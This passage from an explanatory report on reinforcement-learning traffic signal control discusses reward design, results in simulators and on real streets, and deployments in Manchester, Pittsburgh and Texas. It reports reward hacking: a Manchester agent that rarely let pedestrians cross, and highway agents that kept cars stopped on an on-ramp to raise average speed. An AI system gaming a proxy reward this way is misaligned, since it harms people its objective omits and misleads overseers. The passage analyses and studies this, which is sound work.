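| Queue length | not tuned | 7.9 | 16 | 10.7 | 18 |
| Average speed and number of pedestrians waiting | not tuned | 7.9 | 15 | 12.3 | 15 |
| Longest queue first (no learning) | none | 6.9 | 196 | 10.0 | 397 |
| Actuated control (no learning) | none | 10.6 | 38 | 18.7 | 52 |

With equal weights, the delay reward produced the shortest vehicle waits of any RL agent in normal traffic, but pedestrians waited more than 14 minutes on average.

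That figure almost certainly means that hardly anyone crossed. Each simulation lasted 1,800 seconds. If people arrived at a steady rate and nobody crossed, their average wait by the end would be 900 seconds, close to the reported 849.52. The figure is also identical, to the hundredth of a second, at all three levels of vehicle demand. If the agent had run the pedestrian stage in response to traffic, the wait would have changed with the traffic. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton write that such agents rarely, if ever, served pedestrians. Many real people would have crossed on red rather than wait a quarter of an hour, and average waiting time doesn't measure that danger.

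Changing the weights to 0.05 for vehicles and 0.95 for pedestrians cut the pedestrians' wait to 26 seconds and added only 1.5 seconds to the average vehicle's. Equal weights had probably favored vehicles because the vehicle term in this delay reward is so large. With equal weights, pedestrians waited 850 seconds under the delay reward but 41 under the waiting-time reward, and the two formulas differ only in their vehicle term. The delay reward's vehicle term is much larger because it includes slow driving and goes back to the moment each vehicle came into view of the sensors, not just to the last decision. A weight of 0.5 is therefore a poor guide to priority unless the two terms are of similar size.

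A larger pedestrian weight does not always help pedestrians. With the throughput reward, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.95 lengthened pedestrians' average wait in normal traffic from 24 to 52 and then 101 seconds. Some of this increase may be due to chance in training, since each result comes from only one agent. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton conclude that the right weights depend on the form of the reward as well as on the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. A weight that works in normal traffic may also fail in heavier traffic. Under one version of the delay reward, which adjusts for demand and gives pedestrians a weight of 0.8, their waits were 45 seconds in normal traffic, 122 at the peak and 405 when the junction was overloaded.

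The queue and speed rewards needed no such tuning. In normal traffic, the four speed rewards kept average waits to about 8 seconds for vehicles and 15 to 17 for pedestrians, better for both groups than actuated control. They combine the earlier average-speed term with a pedestrian term, which is either the total waiting time or the number of people waiting, as a fraction of a chosen maximum and capped at 1. Both terms therefore range from 0 to 1, so neither can swamp the other. (The printed formula adds the pedestrian term, which would reward the agent for keeping people waiting. The results suggest that the program subtracted it.)

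This design still involves a judgment about priorities, because halving the chosen maximum doubles the penalty for each second a pedestrian waits, just as doubling a weight would. Once the total reaches the maximum, further waiting adds no penalty.

A controller that doesn't learn can also fail this way. The longest-queue rule, for example, runs the pedestrian stage only when more people are waiting to cross than there are vehicles at any one sensor. In normal traffic, it made pedestrians wait more than three minutes on average.

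Whether the equal-weight delay agent counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition depends on the city's goal. Compared with actuated control as the base policy, over half an hour of normal traffic the agent saves about 860 vehicles 4.2 seconds each, or some 3,600 vehicle-seconds in total, but makes each pedestrian wait 811 seconds longer. If the goal is to minimize total waiting, with vehicles and pedestrians weighted equally, the agent does worse than the base policy once five or more pedestrians arrive per half hour. If the city cares only about vehicle delay, the agent is an improvement.

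### Cars that never leave the on-ramp

The best-known experiments on misspecified rewards in road traffic involve autonomous cars, not traffic signals. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained RL agents to drive a few of these cars among simulated human drivers. In one setting, cars from an on-ramp had to merge onto a highway. The true reward penalized long commutes and hard acceleration. The researchers replaced it with flawed proxies and observed how the results changed as they gave the agent larger neural networks.

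One proxy reward measured average speed instead of commute time. Agents with small networks learned to merge their cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Agents with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp.

Suppose nineteen cars are travelling at 100 km/h and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all twenty slow to 94 km/h, the average speed is 94. If it keeps waiting, the average is 95, so a reward based on average speed favours leaving it there, even though its driver never arrives. The same could happen at a signal where one car waits on a side road. Average speed was still among the best rewards in Manchester, but the side roads there carried considerable traffic, so holding them at red would have lowered the average.

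Pan and colleagues sort their flawed rewards into three types. Misweighting is what this section calls a wrong weight. An "ontological" error is a form of bad measurement that uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as speed instead of commute time. A "scope" error measures the right thing over too small an area and so leaves something out, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. None of the three types covers how people respond, and the simulated drivers follow a fixed model of driving.

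With three of the four traffic proxies, the true reward fell as the agent's neural network grew. The same happened with two of the five proxies in other settings (a pandemic, blood-sugar control and a video game). The harmless traffic proxy gave too little weight to acceleration. In the three harmful traffic cases, the agent behaved acceptably up to a certain network size, beyond which it switched to a different strategy and the true reward dropped suddenly. An engineer who tested a small model and then deployed a larger one would have had little warning. The researchers also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with a trusted agent's. On the average-speed task, two of the three detectors they report scored 53 and 55 percent, where guessing would score 50.

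Laidlaw and colleagues later measured the damage in the same traffic simulation, with total commute time as the true goal. Their scores are negative, so closer to zero is better.

| How the agent drives | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy, modelled on human drivers | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, with a penalty for straying from the base policy | −1.15 |
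| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Under the base policy, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes, so speed seemed a sensible proxy. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their behaviour didn't show whether speed would still go with shorter commutes if cars did. Optimizing speed without a penalty made the result 25 times worse than ordinary driving. The penalty that prevented this applies to situations the base policy rarely reaches, such as a permanently blocked ramp. The table gives the result for the best penalty strength tested. Researchers can find that strength in a simulation by checking the true reward, but a city has no such number.

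Even a small reward for an intermediate step can keep an agent from pursuing its real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which a useful intermediate state earns one-twentieth as much reward as the goal. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a long period without reward, so it earns the most by staying in the intermediate state forever. A bonus for keeping traffic moving could have the same flaw, since movement is only a means of getting people to their destinations.

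Another approach is to correct the reward after seeing what it produces. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on the flawed proxy and pair examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy. A judge picks the better example in each pair, and the program uses these choices to learn a correction to the reward, mostly by lowering the value of behaviour the judge rejected. On the ramp problem, the repaired reward led to better results than the reference policy. Learning a new reward from such judgments worked about as well there, but repair had a clearer advantage in other settings. The judgments came from the simulator's true reward with some random error, whereas residents and traffic engineers might disagree about which of two junctions works better.

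Another option is to stop the optimization early. In small abstract problems, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a cautious stopping rule always prevented the decline in true reward, but the agent lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward it could have earned.

### Does whatever the reward omits always lose?

The controller maximizes its reward. If that reward omits or underweights a group that competes with vehicles for green time, the worry is that the group will lose out unless a constraint protects it.

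Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, but the proxy includes only some of them. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the agent could take resources from it to improve an attribute that the proxy includes. At a junction, the resource is green time. The controller could give vehicles any second that the pedestrian stage takes from a busy road, and the lowest possible value for pedestrians is never getting to cross. In the model, the person's total loss can be unlimited only if gains in the included attributes also cannot keep making up for losses in the omitted ones.

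However, a trained controller follows the best policy its training happened to find, which isn't necessarily the one that maximizes R, so X can suffer even when R includes it. Imperfect training sometimes helps, as with the small networks that let cars merge. But it can also do harm, as with the Manchester delay agent, whose reward included pedestrians. If the pedestrian term counted a person's whole wait, the penalty for ignoring the button kept growing, and a perfect maximizer would eventually have run the pedestrian stage. The agent's state covered only 12 seconds, so it could not distinguish a 15-second wait from a 15-minute one. Its discount factor was 0.8, so a reward ten extensions (six seconds) away counted for only 11 percent of its value. Either limitation could have prevented the agent from learning that stopping the traffic was worthwhile.

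Designers can avoid leaving pedestrians out of the reward. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (Poudel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated eight signals along a 750-metre road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina. For pedestrians and vehicles separately, its reward multiplies the number waiting by the longest individual wait and makes the penalty grow exponentially. At twice the observed demand, one RL agent cut the average pedestrian wait from 6.0 to 2.0 seconds and the average vehicle wait from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds, compared with fixed-time signals. The site was favourable because pedestrians outnumbered vehicles by eleven to one, and the researchers still had to choose the constants that scale the two groups by experiment.

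Using the longest wait also keeps a good average from hiding one very long wait. *DeCoR* (2026), a system that optimizes street layout and signal timing together, uses similar rewards. The exponential version of its reward reduced the longest waits by 32 percent for vehicles and 18 percent for pedestrians.

How much pedestrians and vehicles compete for green time also varies. In Manchester they competed for all of it, because the pedestrian stage stopped every vehicle. At the main junction in *DeCoR*, people can cross the side streets while traffic on the main road has green, so a controller rewarded only for serving vehicles would still let them cross whenever it served that traffic. Pedestrians there compete with vehicles only when they need longer to cross than the vehicles need to clear, or when they want to cross the main road. At quiet times there may be enough green time for everyone.

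A common reply to this argument is that a gap in the reward doesn't matter if the controller must obey firm rules, and some rules do guarantee service. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* fixes the order of the stages and lets the agent choose only the length of each green, from 15 to 60 seconds. The agent therefore can't skip anyone who has a stage in the sequence. With four stages and five-second intergreens, no red would last more than 200 seconds, but every red would last at least 65, even on an empty road.

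Other rules protect less than they seem to. A maximum green time would not have helped Manchester's pedestrians, because the agent could have alternated between the two vehicle stages forever. Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, limit how long a green may last and how many times in a row the controller may skip a stage or a movement. But their RL agents learn these limits through a penalty, and the limits apply to an expected total, so individual violations remain possible. The penalty is also averaged over the twelve movements at each junction. If the controller always skipped one movement and treated the others properly, the average violation at that junction would be only a twelfth. All twelve are vehicle movements, and the reward counts only vehicles, so the controller could keep a pedestrian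 waiting indefinitely without breaking any of the rules.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints replace the problem of designing a reward with the problem of designing constraints. Someone still has to know in advance what needs protecting. A firm limit in the signal controller, such as a maximum wait, is stronger than a learned penalty, but it must also be set to the right value. In the model crossing from the start of this section, a controller that ignores pedestrians but must serve them every 120 seconds gives them an average wait of 60 seconds, close to the ideal 55. If ten people a minute begin to use the crossing, the best interval drops to 35 seconds. The controller still serves them only every 120 seconds, because it gains nothing from doing so sooner.

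## Why results in a traffic simulator may not hold on the street

Researchers usually train and test RL signal controllers in simulators. SUMO, the simulator used in the Manchester experiments, moves each car separately. At each step of a second or less, a car-following model sets a car's speed from the speed of the car ahead and the distance to it. The control program then reads the positions and speeds, computes the reward and chooses a stage. Kwesiga and colleagues, for example, compute their penalty by dividing SUMO's "time loss" for each vehicle by 300 seconds and adding up the results.

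A few settings in the car-following model therefore determine how many cars a green can serve. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, a set of tests for moving controllers from simulation to reality, list several sets of values. In their standard set, drivers stay one second behind the car in front and leave at least half a metre. In another, for lightly loaded vehicles, they stay 1.5 seconds behind and leave at least 2.5 metres. The shortest time between two cars passing the same point is roughly

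h = τ + (L + g) / v

Here τ is the time gap, L the length of a car, g the minimum distance and v the speed. At 13.4 metres per second (48 km/h), the standard set gives 1.0 + (4.3 + 0.5) / 13.4 = 1.36 seconds, or about 2,650 cars an hour in one lane. The other set, with cars five metres long, gives 2.06 seconds, or about 1,750 cars an hour. Cars starting from rest take longer with both sets, but an agent trained with the standard set would still learn from queues that clear much faster than they do with the other set.

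### What simulators fix or leave out

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* distinguishes the real data in its model of a Kuwaiti junction from the assumptions. The hourly traffic counts and road layout are real, but the queue discharge rate comes from SUMO's default settings, and nobody checked the shares of turning traffic against observed turns. The model also assumes that every vehicle is the same type of passenger car and that every driver obeys the signal. Kwesiga and colleagues simulate a hypothetical junction with no right turns.

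In such models, demand is an input, so the same cars arrive by the same routes however well the signal works. The simulator also has the exact position of every vehicle, which no detector can supply. Most of the models leave out pedestrians, and those that include them may have them wait longer than real people would. In a simulation of Manchester, for example, pedestrians kept waiting even though they hardly ever got a green light.

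Crashes are also missing from the simulation because SUMO turns any would-be collision at a junction into an emergency stop, as Al Rafi and colleagues explain. They instead count near misses, where a car would hit the one ahead within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. This count covers only rear-end conflicts, not those between cars whose paths cross.

A simulator is thus a proxy for the street, just as the reward is a proxy for the city's goal. Let U be the value to the city of running a given controller on the street, R the reward it would earn there and S the reward it earns in the simulator, all on the same scale. Then

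S − U = (S − R) + (R − U)

The first bracket is the simulator's error and the second is the reward's. The two may cancel out for any one controller, but training selects for a high S, so it tends to favour controllers whose simulated score is too high. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. For instance, Su and Deng found with max-pressure control that very short greens score well until the simulator includes the time lost at each signal change.

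### The RESCO benchmark of 2021

By 2021, papers had claimed the best results for several RL methods, each tested on its own scenarios. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) compared them on a common benchmark called RESCO. It uses SUMO models of Cologne and Ingolstadt that transport researchers already accepted, with real street layouts and calibrated traffic. The benchmark has three tasks for each city: a single junction, a corridor and a downtown district. The controllers choose a stage every ten seconds and receive data on vehicles within 200 metres.

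Two of the methods, MPLight and FMA2C, were designed to coordinate junctions. MPLight trains one neural network for all junctions, with pressure as the reward. FMA2C adds managing agents that set goals for groups of junctions. IDQN instead gives each junction its own deep Q-learning agent, and IPPO does the same with proximal policy optimization.

Ault and Sharon first checked their versions of the methods on artificial 16-junction grids like those in the original papers. MPLight beat max-pressure control by 11 percent, close to the 13 percent originally reported, and FMA2C beat IDQN by 44 percent. The ranking of the methods changed on the German streets. The table gives average delay per vehicle in seconds, from each method's best training episode and averaged over five runs.

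| Method | Ingolstadt junction | Ingolstadt corridor | Ingolstadt district | Cologne junction | Cologne corridor | Cologne district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDQN | 21.5 | 31.2 | 59.6 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 22.1 |
| IPPO | 19.9 | 30.7 | 67.7 | 55.1 | 22.1 | 21.5 |
| MPLight | 28.3 | 48.2 | 78.2 | 28.7 | 83.7 | 60.4 |
| FMA2C | 25.4 | 49.0 | 90.4 | 30.1 | 25.4 | 33.3 |

IDQN had less delay than MPLight and FMA2C on all six tasks. IPPO reached the lowest delay on four, but its training was unstable, and over the last ten episodes IDQN did best on every task except the Cologne district. MPLight's 78 seconds in the Ingolstadt district was also temporary, and its delay later rose above 200 seconds. Ault and Sharon suspect that one shared network cannot suit junctions of very different shapes, a weakness that would not show up on a uniform grid.

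IDQN's lead may partly reflect how the comparison was set up. IDQN was based on Ault and Sharon's own earlier design, the methods used different rewards, and the researchers did not tune any method to the individual tasks. Even so, a method that won by 44 percent on a grid lost on all six realistic tasks, and those tasks were still simulations.

### When the traffic changes

Kwesiga and colleagues trained one RL model on a single traffic pattern and another on three patterns, then tested both on patterns neither had trained on. They scored the difference between patterns from 0 (identical) to 1. They also optimized the actuated controller for each test pattern, an advantage the RL models did not have.

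The first model beat actuated control for most movements on a pattern that differed by 0.22 from the one it was trained on. On the least similar pattern, which differed by 0.60, vehicles in two eastbound movements waited longer than they did under actuated control. The model trained on three patterns performed well on both. Its performance took about 1,250 training episodes to level off, compared with 500 for the first model, but it did about as well as the first model on the original pattern.

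One of the controller's three training patterns was much closer to the hard pattern, differing from it by only 0.35, which makes its success on that pattern less surprising. The tests also covered only demand between half the junction's capacity and slightly above capacity. The choice of controller matters less outside that range, because minimum green times largely determine the timings in lighter traffic and most greens run to their maximum in heavier traffic.

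Song and colleagues varied the amount of traffic instead. They mapped each controller's capacity region, the set of demand levels at which its queues remain stable. Cars that cannot enter the simulated corridor wait in an unlimited queue outside it, and the length of that queue shows whether the controller can handle the demand.

All three kinds of RL controller had larger capacity regions than max-pressure control. They were trained with 700 vehicles an hour on each approach. One used a single agent for all three junctions, another used a separate agent for each junction, and the third used identical copies of one agent. In heavy traffic within all three regions, the single agent produced the shortest travel times, and the separate agents' times were only slightly longer.

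The copied agent also worked on a road with 13 junctions without further training. At the best spacing, 700 metres, 57 percent of cars drove the whole length without stopping. At a single junction, 93 percent passed without stopping, so if the 13 junctions had acted independently, only about 39 percent (0.93¹³) would have driven the whole length without a stop. But the setup was very simple, with one lane each way, no turning traffic, a decision every 17 seconds and main-road traffic in only one direction.

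### Moving a controller to a second simulator

Al Rafi and colleagues trained RL controllers in one simulator, CityFlow, and then ran them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the street. They first adjusted the driver settings until a controller's average travel time differed by no more than about 19 seconds between the two simulators on each of ten road networks. Then they introduced faults: poorer sensing, delayed or forbidden signal changes, different driving behavior, or an objective that differed from the training reward. They tested two RL controllers in 33 such settings, along with 18 methods meant to limit the damage.

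The table shows how a DQN controller performed on six of the networks when detectors covered only the last 100 metres before the stop line. The researchers put the reach of video detectors even lower, at about 60 metres. The figures are average travel times in seconds. "Best remedy" is whichever of six methods worked best on that network.

| Network (junctions) | RL, full detection | RL, 100 m | RL, 100 m, best remedy | Fixed timings (no learning) | Max-pressure, 100 m (no learning) |
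|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe (1) | 151 | 179 | 155 | 198 | 149 |
| Bullhead City (1) | 127 | 2,333 | 127 | 183 | 123 |
| Cologne (1) | 55 | 59 | 52 | 114 | 55 |
| Cologne (3) | 71 | 451 | 71 | 169 | 72 |
| Tempe (16) | 82 | 215 | 211 | 133 | 223 |
| Hangzhou (16) | 359 | 951 | 800 | 559 | 394 |

With no remedy for missing detector readings, the RL controller did worse on six of the ten networks than a fixed plan that gives every stage 30 seconds and uses no detectors. At the Bullhead City junction, it let through 81 vehicles in an hour, compared with 1,373 when a program reconstructed the missing readings.

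The damage did not always grow as the detection range shrank. On a three-junction network in Bullhead City, average travel time was 2,076 seconds with 50 metres of detection but only 386 with 20 metres. A neural network's response to unfamiliar inputs is hard to predict, and each figure comes from a single run.

A delay between the controller's decision and the change of lights did the most harm, but it was also among the easiest faults to fix. Methods that predict the traffic at the moment the lights change recovered most of the lost performance, while training with the delay but without that prediction recovered little. For poor sensing, different driving behavior and changed objectives, no method helped on every network, and in some cases every method made performance worse.

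One of the changed objectives also used a flawed proxy. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference in the number of vehicles served from competing approaches. In gridlock no vehicles are served, so the difference is close to zero, and a controller with gridlocked traffic scored better than a fair one until the researchers added a penalty for waiting.

The losses on a real street could be larger or smaller than those in SUMO. The remedies would probably look less impressive, because each reported result averages the best five of up to 100 one-hour trials in the target environment. A city would have to run those trials on live traffic.

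### Simulated cars and a real controller

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the cars are simulated, but a controller of the kind found in roadside cabinets runs the lights. The State of Oregon's *HILS Instruction Manual* explains that simulators may lack the functions of advanced controllers, and that testing new timings in a laboratory first can prevent costly errors. The Minnesota Department of Transportation used this method to test max-pressure control, which does not learn. Its report *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) says that nobody had yet tried max-pressure control on actual signals in the United States.

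Commercial controllers run stored plans by default, whereas many RL agents choose the next stage directly. Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, wrote software to connect such agents to a controller. It rejects conflicting stages, passes each valid choice to the controller and waits for the yellow and all-red to finish. Any command that arrives during this wait is lost, and training in an ordinary simulator would not prepare an agent for that. If the right lights do not appear within ten seconds, the software stops sending commands until it receives a reset.

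The software added less than a millisecond of delay on average, and changing stage took about 5.2 seconds instead of the nominal five. The delays that did so much harm in Al Rafi and colleagues' tests lasted 20 to 60 seconds and represented junctions with countdown displays, so that result may not apply to ordinary junctions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the equipment carries out commands, not whether a trained RL agent improves traffic.

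The detectors in such a test are still simulated. *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes real detectors at four junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where the team ran an optimizer that does not use RL. The cameras gave a poor view of distant traffic. Where no detector produced good data, the team entered constant values based on past observations. An RL agent there would have received those constants instead of the live counts it had trained on.

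### The controller to beat

A reported gain also depends on the baseline, the controller that the new one replaces. In the Kuwait study, average delay was 50.7 seconds per vehicle with fixed timings, 41.5 with what the study calls actuated control and 27.2 with RL. RL therefore cut delay by 46 percent compared with fixed timings, but by 34 percent compared with actuated control. If the baseline delay had been 30 seconds, the cut would have been 9 percent.

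Both Kuwait baselines are fairly weak. The fixed timings stay the same all day, unlike ordinary time-of-day plans. The "actuated" rule sets the length of each green in advance, at 15 seconds plus 0.9 seconds for every queued car, up to 60 seconds. Ten cars spread over several lanes get 24 seconds, although they need only a few seconds. Ordinary actuated control would detect the gap behind them and could end the green at the 15-second minimum.

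Kwesiga and colleagues object that researchers often compare RL only with fixed timings, although actuated control is the most common practice. Their gains of 11 to 32 percent over optimized actuated control are therefore more informative than a larger gain over fixed timings.

Even that comparison changes both the controller and the data it receives. The RL controller receives a count of the vehicles in every lane, while actuated control normally needs only to detect whether vehicles are still crossing. Part of the gain may therefore come from better data rather than learning. One way to find out is to give the same data to a simple rule. In Al Rafi and colleagues' results, max-pressure control with only 100 metres of detection roughly matched the RL controller with full detection on four of the six networks in the table. In the first Manchester study, a rule that serves the longest queue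 came within 1.3 seconds of the best RL agent at medium demand. At some junctions, a city might get most of the benefit from new detectors and a simple rule.

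## Which systems run real junctions and what their reported gains show

Many cities now have traffic signals that their suppliers describe as AI. The label covers RL agents that choose the next stage, planners that use a traffic model to search for a good schedule, and software that only sends suggestions to an engineer. The method matters because a good result from a planner is not evidence that RL works at real junctions.

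### RL in Greater Manchester and Cambridge

The clearest case of RL at live junctions is Smart Junctions, which the British sensor company VivaCity (formerly spelled Vivacity Labs) developed with Transport for Greater Manchester, the public body that runs the region's signals. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues compared rewards for a Manchester junction in 2020. Three of them worked for VivaCity, and they mention in their paper that the research had since been used on real traffic.

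Smart Junctions went live in early 2020 and was controlling three neighbouring junctions in Salford by September (Traffic Technology Today, 2020). A year later, one agent controlled five junctions on the main orbital route along the border between Manchester and Salford. The company describes its method in *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* (Highways News). It uses past data from its sensors, which distinguish nine types of road user, to calibrate a simulation of the area. The agent trains in the simulation, then controls the real signals using live sensor data. The article doesn't mention any further learning on the street.

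VivaCity has published several figures that are easy to confuse. A simulation of six junctions showed a 45 percent cut in waiting time compared with actuated control. Early field data showed a 30 percent cut in journey times, but that figure covers only "key routes". The most detailed field result is a 23 percent cut in the time vehicles take to get through one junction. VivaCity (2022) reports an average of 55 seconds under the existing system (103,525 journeys) and 43 seconds under RL (57,660 journeys).

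There are too many journeys for chance differences between drivers to explain a 12-second gap, but differences in traffic conditions might explain some of it. The figures probably come from a test in which VivaCity alternated between the two controllers at one junction, using RL only between 7am and 7pm. The company doesn't say how it chose the hours for each controller.

In an invented example, a trip through the junction takes 65 seconds at peak times and 40 seconds at other times under either controller. The existing system would average 55 seconds if 60 percent of its journeys were at peak times, while RL would average 43 seconds only if 12 percent of its journeys were. Such a large imbalance seems unlikely, but peak shares of 60 percent for the existing system and 50 percent for RL would still account for 2.5 seconds of the 12-second difference.

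The gain also depends on the condition of the old system. VivaCity argues in its article that SCOOT often loses up to 30 percent of its performance over time, because recalibration is manual and expensive. If the existing timings at the test junction were out of date, an engineer could have achieved part of the gain by recalibrating them. VivaCity also measured the 23 percent itself. It wrote at the time that it would try to arrange an independent evaluation, and that it planned to add the time pedestrians and cyclists spend stopped as a second measure.

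A trial in Cambridge had a stronger baseline. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation 21 July 2021* (2021) set out a 12-month pilot and proposed measuring pedestrian and cyclist waits and bus journey times as well as general traffic. One site was a single junction running MOVA (Microprocessor Optimised Vehicle Actuation), a British program that optimizes one junction from its detector data without RL. Engineers had recalibrated the latest version, MOVA8, for the comparison.

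Against this baseline, the gain in vehicle journey times disappeared. Connecting Cambridgeshire quotes VivaCity's chief executive as saying that the two systems had similar journey times for motor traffic. The same summary reports significant benefits for walking and cycling but gives no waiting times. VivaCity says an outside evaluator made the comparison, but the findings VivaCity lists are about the sensors, which were as accurate as inductive loops by day and night. Even with similar journey times, RL could still be better than a freshly tuned system if the agent stayed well tuned for years without manual work, but a 12-month pilot could not show that.

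VivaCity's trials covered 15 junctions in Greater Manchester over four years, one in Peterborough, and the Cambridge junctions. The company has since launched a product that leaves the existing system controlling the signals and supplies it with better data. VivaCity says more than 180 of the product's sensors detect buses, cyclists and pedestrians at 25 sites in Leeds.

Greater Manchester has also chosen another supplier, Yunex Traffic, for its wider network. Kurrant's *Greater Manchester Deploys Adaptive Traffic Control to Advance Bee Network Goals* (2026) dates the announcement to 5 May 2026. Yunex's system, Yutraffic FUSION, combines live adaptive control with traffic modelling and forecasting. In its announcement, Yunex does not mention RL or say whether any of the trial junctions still use it.

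### Schedule planning in Pittsburgh

Surtrac (Scalable Urban Traffic Control), a system from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, does not use RL. Smith, Barlow and colleagues, in *Smart Urban Signal Networks*, describe it as decentralized and schedule-driven, meaning each junction works out its own schedule for approaching traffic. The program treats the junction as a machine that does one job at a time. Each job is a group of vehicles travelling together, which the program may not split. Changing stage takes time, like resetting the machine for a different job. Each junction also sends its neighbours a forecast of the traffic it is about to release.

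In an invented example of the calculation, four cars are waiting on a side road and need eight seconds to clear. The main road has a green light, and ten cars on it will reach the junction in six seconds and need 20 seconds to clear. Each change of stage takes five seconds.

If the main-road group goes first, it passes without delay and clears after 26 seconds. The side road gets green at 31 seconds, so its four cars wait a total of 124 vehicle-seconds. If the side road goes first, its cars wait five seconds each, or 20 vehicle-seconds in total. The main road then gets green at 18 seconds, 12 seconds after its ten cars arrive, which adds 120 and brings the total to 140. Letting the main road go first therefore causes less delay. With eight cars on the side road, the totals would be 248 with the main road first and 240 with the side road first, so the side road would go first.

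A planner does this calculation with many more groups and possible orders, and repeats it as new vehicles come into view. It doesn't have to learn which choices work through thousands of trial runs, as an RL agent does, but it depends on good predictions of when vehicles will arrive.

Surtrac's pilot began in June 2012 at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood. Its best-known results are 26 percent less travel time and 40 percent less idling time. *Surtrac for the People* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2018) repeats the 40 percent figure and also reports a 20 percent cut in emissions. The pilot was compared with the timings already in use, so its results cannot separate the benefit of live planning from that of replacing old plans. If the old plans had lost effectiveness at the 3 percent a year that the British government once estimated, new fixed plans would have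 delivered some of the gain.

*Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments* describes the pilot's expansion to 18 junctions. By 2018 there were 50, with funding for another 150. Smith's company, Rapid Flow Technologies, had by then also installed the system in Atlanta and three New England cities. Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) reports a plan to equip nearly 150 Pittsburgh junctions on eight busy corridors, partly to reduce the time buses spend idling. Iteris' *CMU Surtrac Signal System*, an entry in a register of transport systems, lists an existing agreement for the university to operate Surtrac for the city.

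The developers recognized early that vehicle flow was too narrow a goal. Barlow and Chen (2014) wrote in *Coping with real world challenges in real time urban traffic control* that the optimization must also account for buses and pedestrians. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes an upgrade that coordinates walk signals with the changing vehicle timings. Based on a preliminary analysis, the team forecast that it would increase walk time by 20 to 70 percent, depending on how far Surtrac's timings at a junction departed from the fixed plan. Longer walk signals would not necessarily shorten the wait for pedestrians.

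### Three thresholds in Texas

DALI (Distributed Agent-based traffic Lights) ran three junctions on Waterview Parkway in Richardson, Texas. Its developers call its programs agents, and it contains some RL, but RL does not choose the signal timings.

*Deployment of a Plug-In Multi-Agent System for Traffic Signal Timing* (Torabi, Zalila-Wenkstern and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which a program at each junction estimates when vehicles will arrive, up to four minutes ahead, using its own loop detectors and messages from neighbouring junctions. The program lists possible timing plans, estimates the total vehicle delay under each, carries out the plan with the lowest estimate and then repeats the process.

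In the paper's example, five cars are approaching. One plan keeps the main road green for nine seconds and delays two side-road cars by four seconds each. The other stops the main road's green after three seconds, gives the side road four seconds of green, and returns the green to the main road before its next car arrives. No car is delayed, so DALI picks the second plan. The example allows only one second of yellow between stages, and a longer, realistic intergreen would make the interruption less attractive.

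When a junction is congested, its program queries the programs at neighbouring junctions about how a longer green would affect traffic there. Those programs query their own neighbours, and so on until the effect becomes negligible or reaches the edge of the city. Each reply is a number rating how acceptable the longer green would be at that junction, and the first program uses the replies to decide whether to extend the green. RL adjusts three thresholds in this procedure: how heavy traffic must be to count as congested, how long it must stay that way, and how small an effect must be for neighbouring programs to ignore it.

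The team could not replace the city's signal controllers, so it sent them false detector readings. The controllers ran in actuated mode and gave green to a movement when it was the only one with a vehicle waiting. To get a particular stage, DALI switched on a virtual detector for that stage and switched off the rest. The controllers still handled the minimum greens and intergreens.

DALI and the city's usual system, which works along the lines of SCATS, each had control for 260 hours. Average delay at a junction was 27.9 seconds per vehicle under the city's system and 16.7 under DALI, a 40 percent reduction. But 118 of DALI's hours fell at weekends, compared with 71 of the city system's. Weekend traffic is lighter, so the raw averages overstate DALI's advantage.

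The different mix of days does not explain the whole gain. In weekday peak hours alone, delay fell 44 percent, from 43.2 to 24.4 seconds. The smallest reduction, outside the weekday peaks, was about 31 percent.

Other differences are harder to assess. In heavy rain, the loops worked poorly and communication slowed down, so the team had DALI hand control back to the city's system. If the city system's 260 hours included such weather, the comparison favoured DALI. Roadworks at one junction while DALI was running may have made its results worse. The paper gives average traffic volumes for the whole test but not for each system separately. DALI's developers and city staff wrote the paper.

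The deployment took two years of preparation, including a simulated copy of the city's network and tests with real controllers. After the trial, Richardson began a year-long upgrade of its detectors and communications so it could install DALI at more junctions.

### Recommendations, platforms and Beijing's large models

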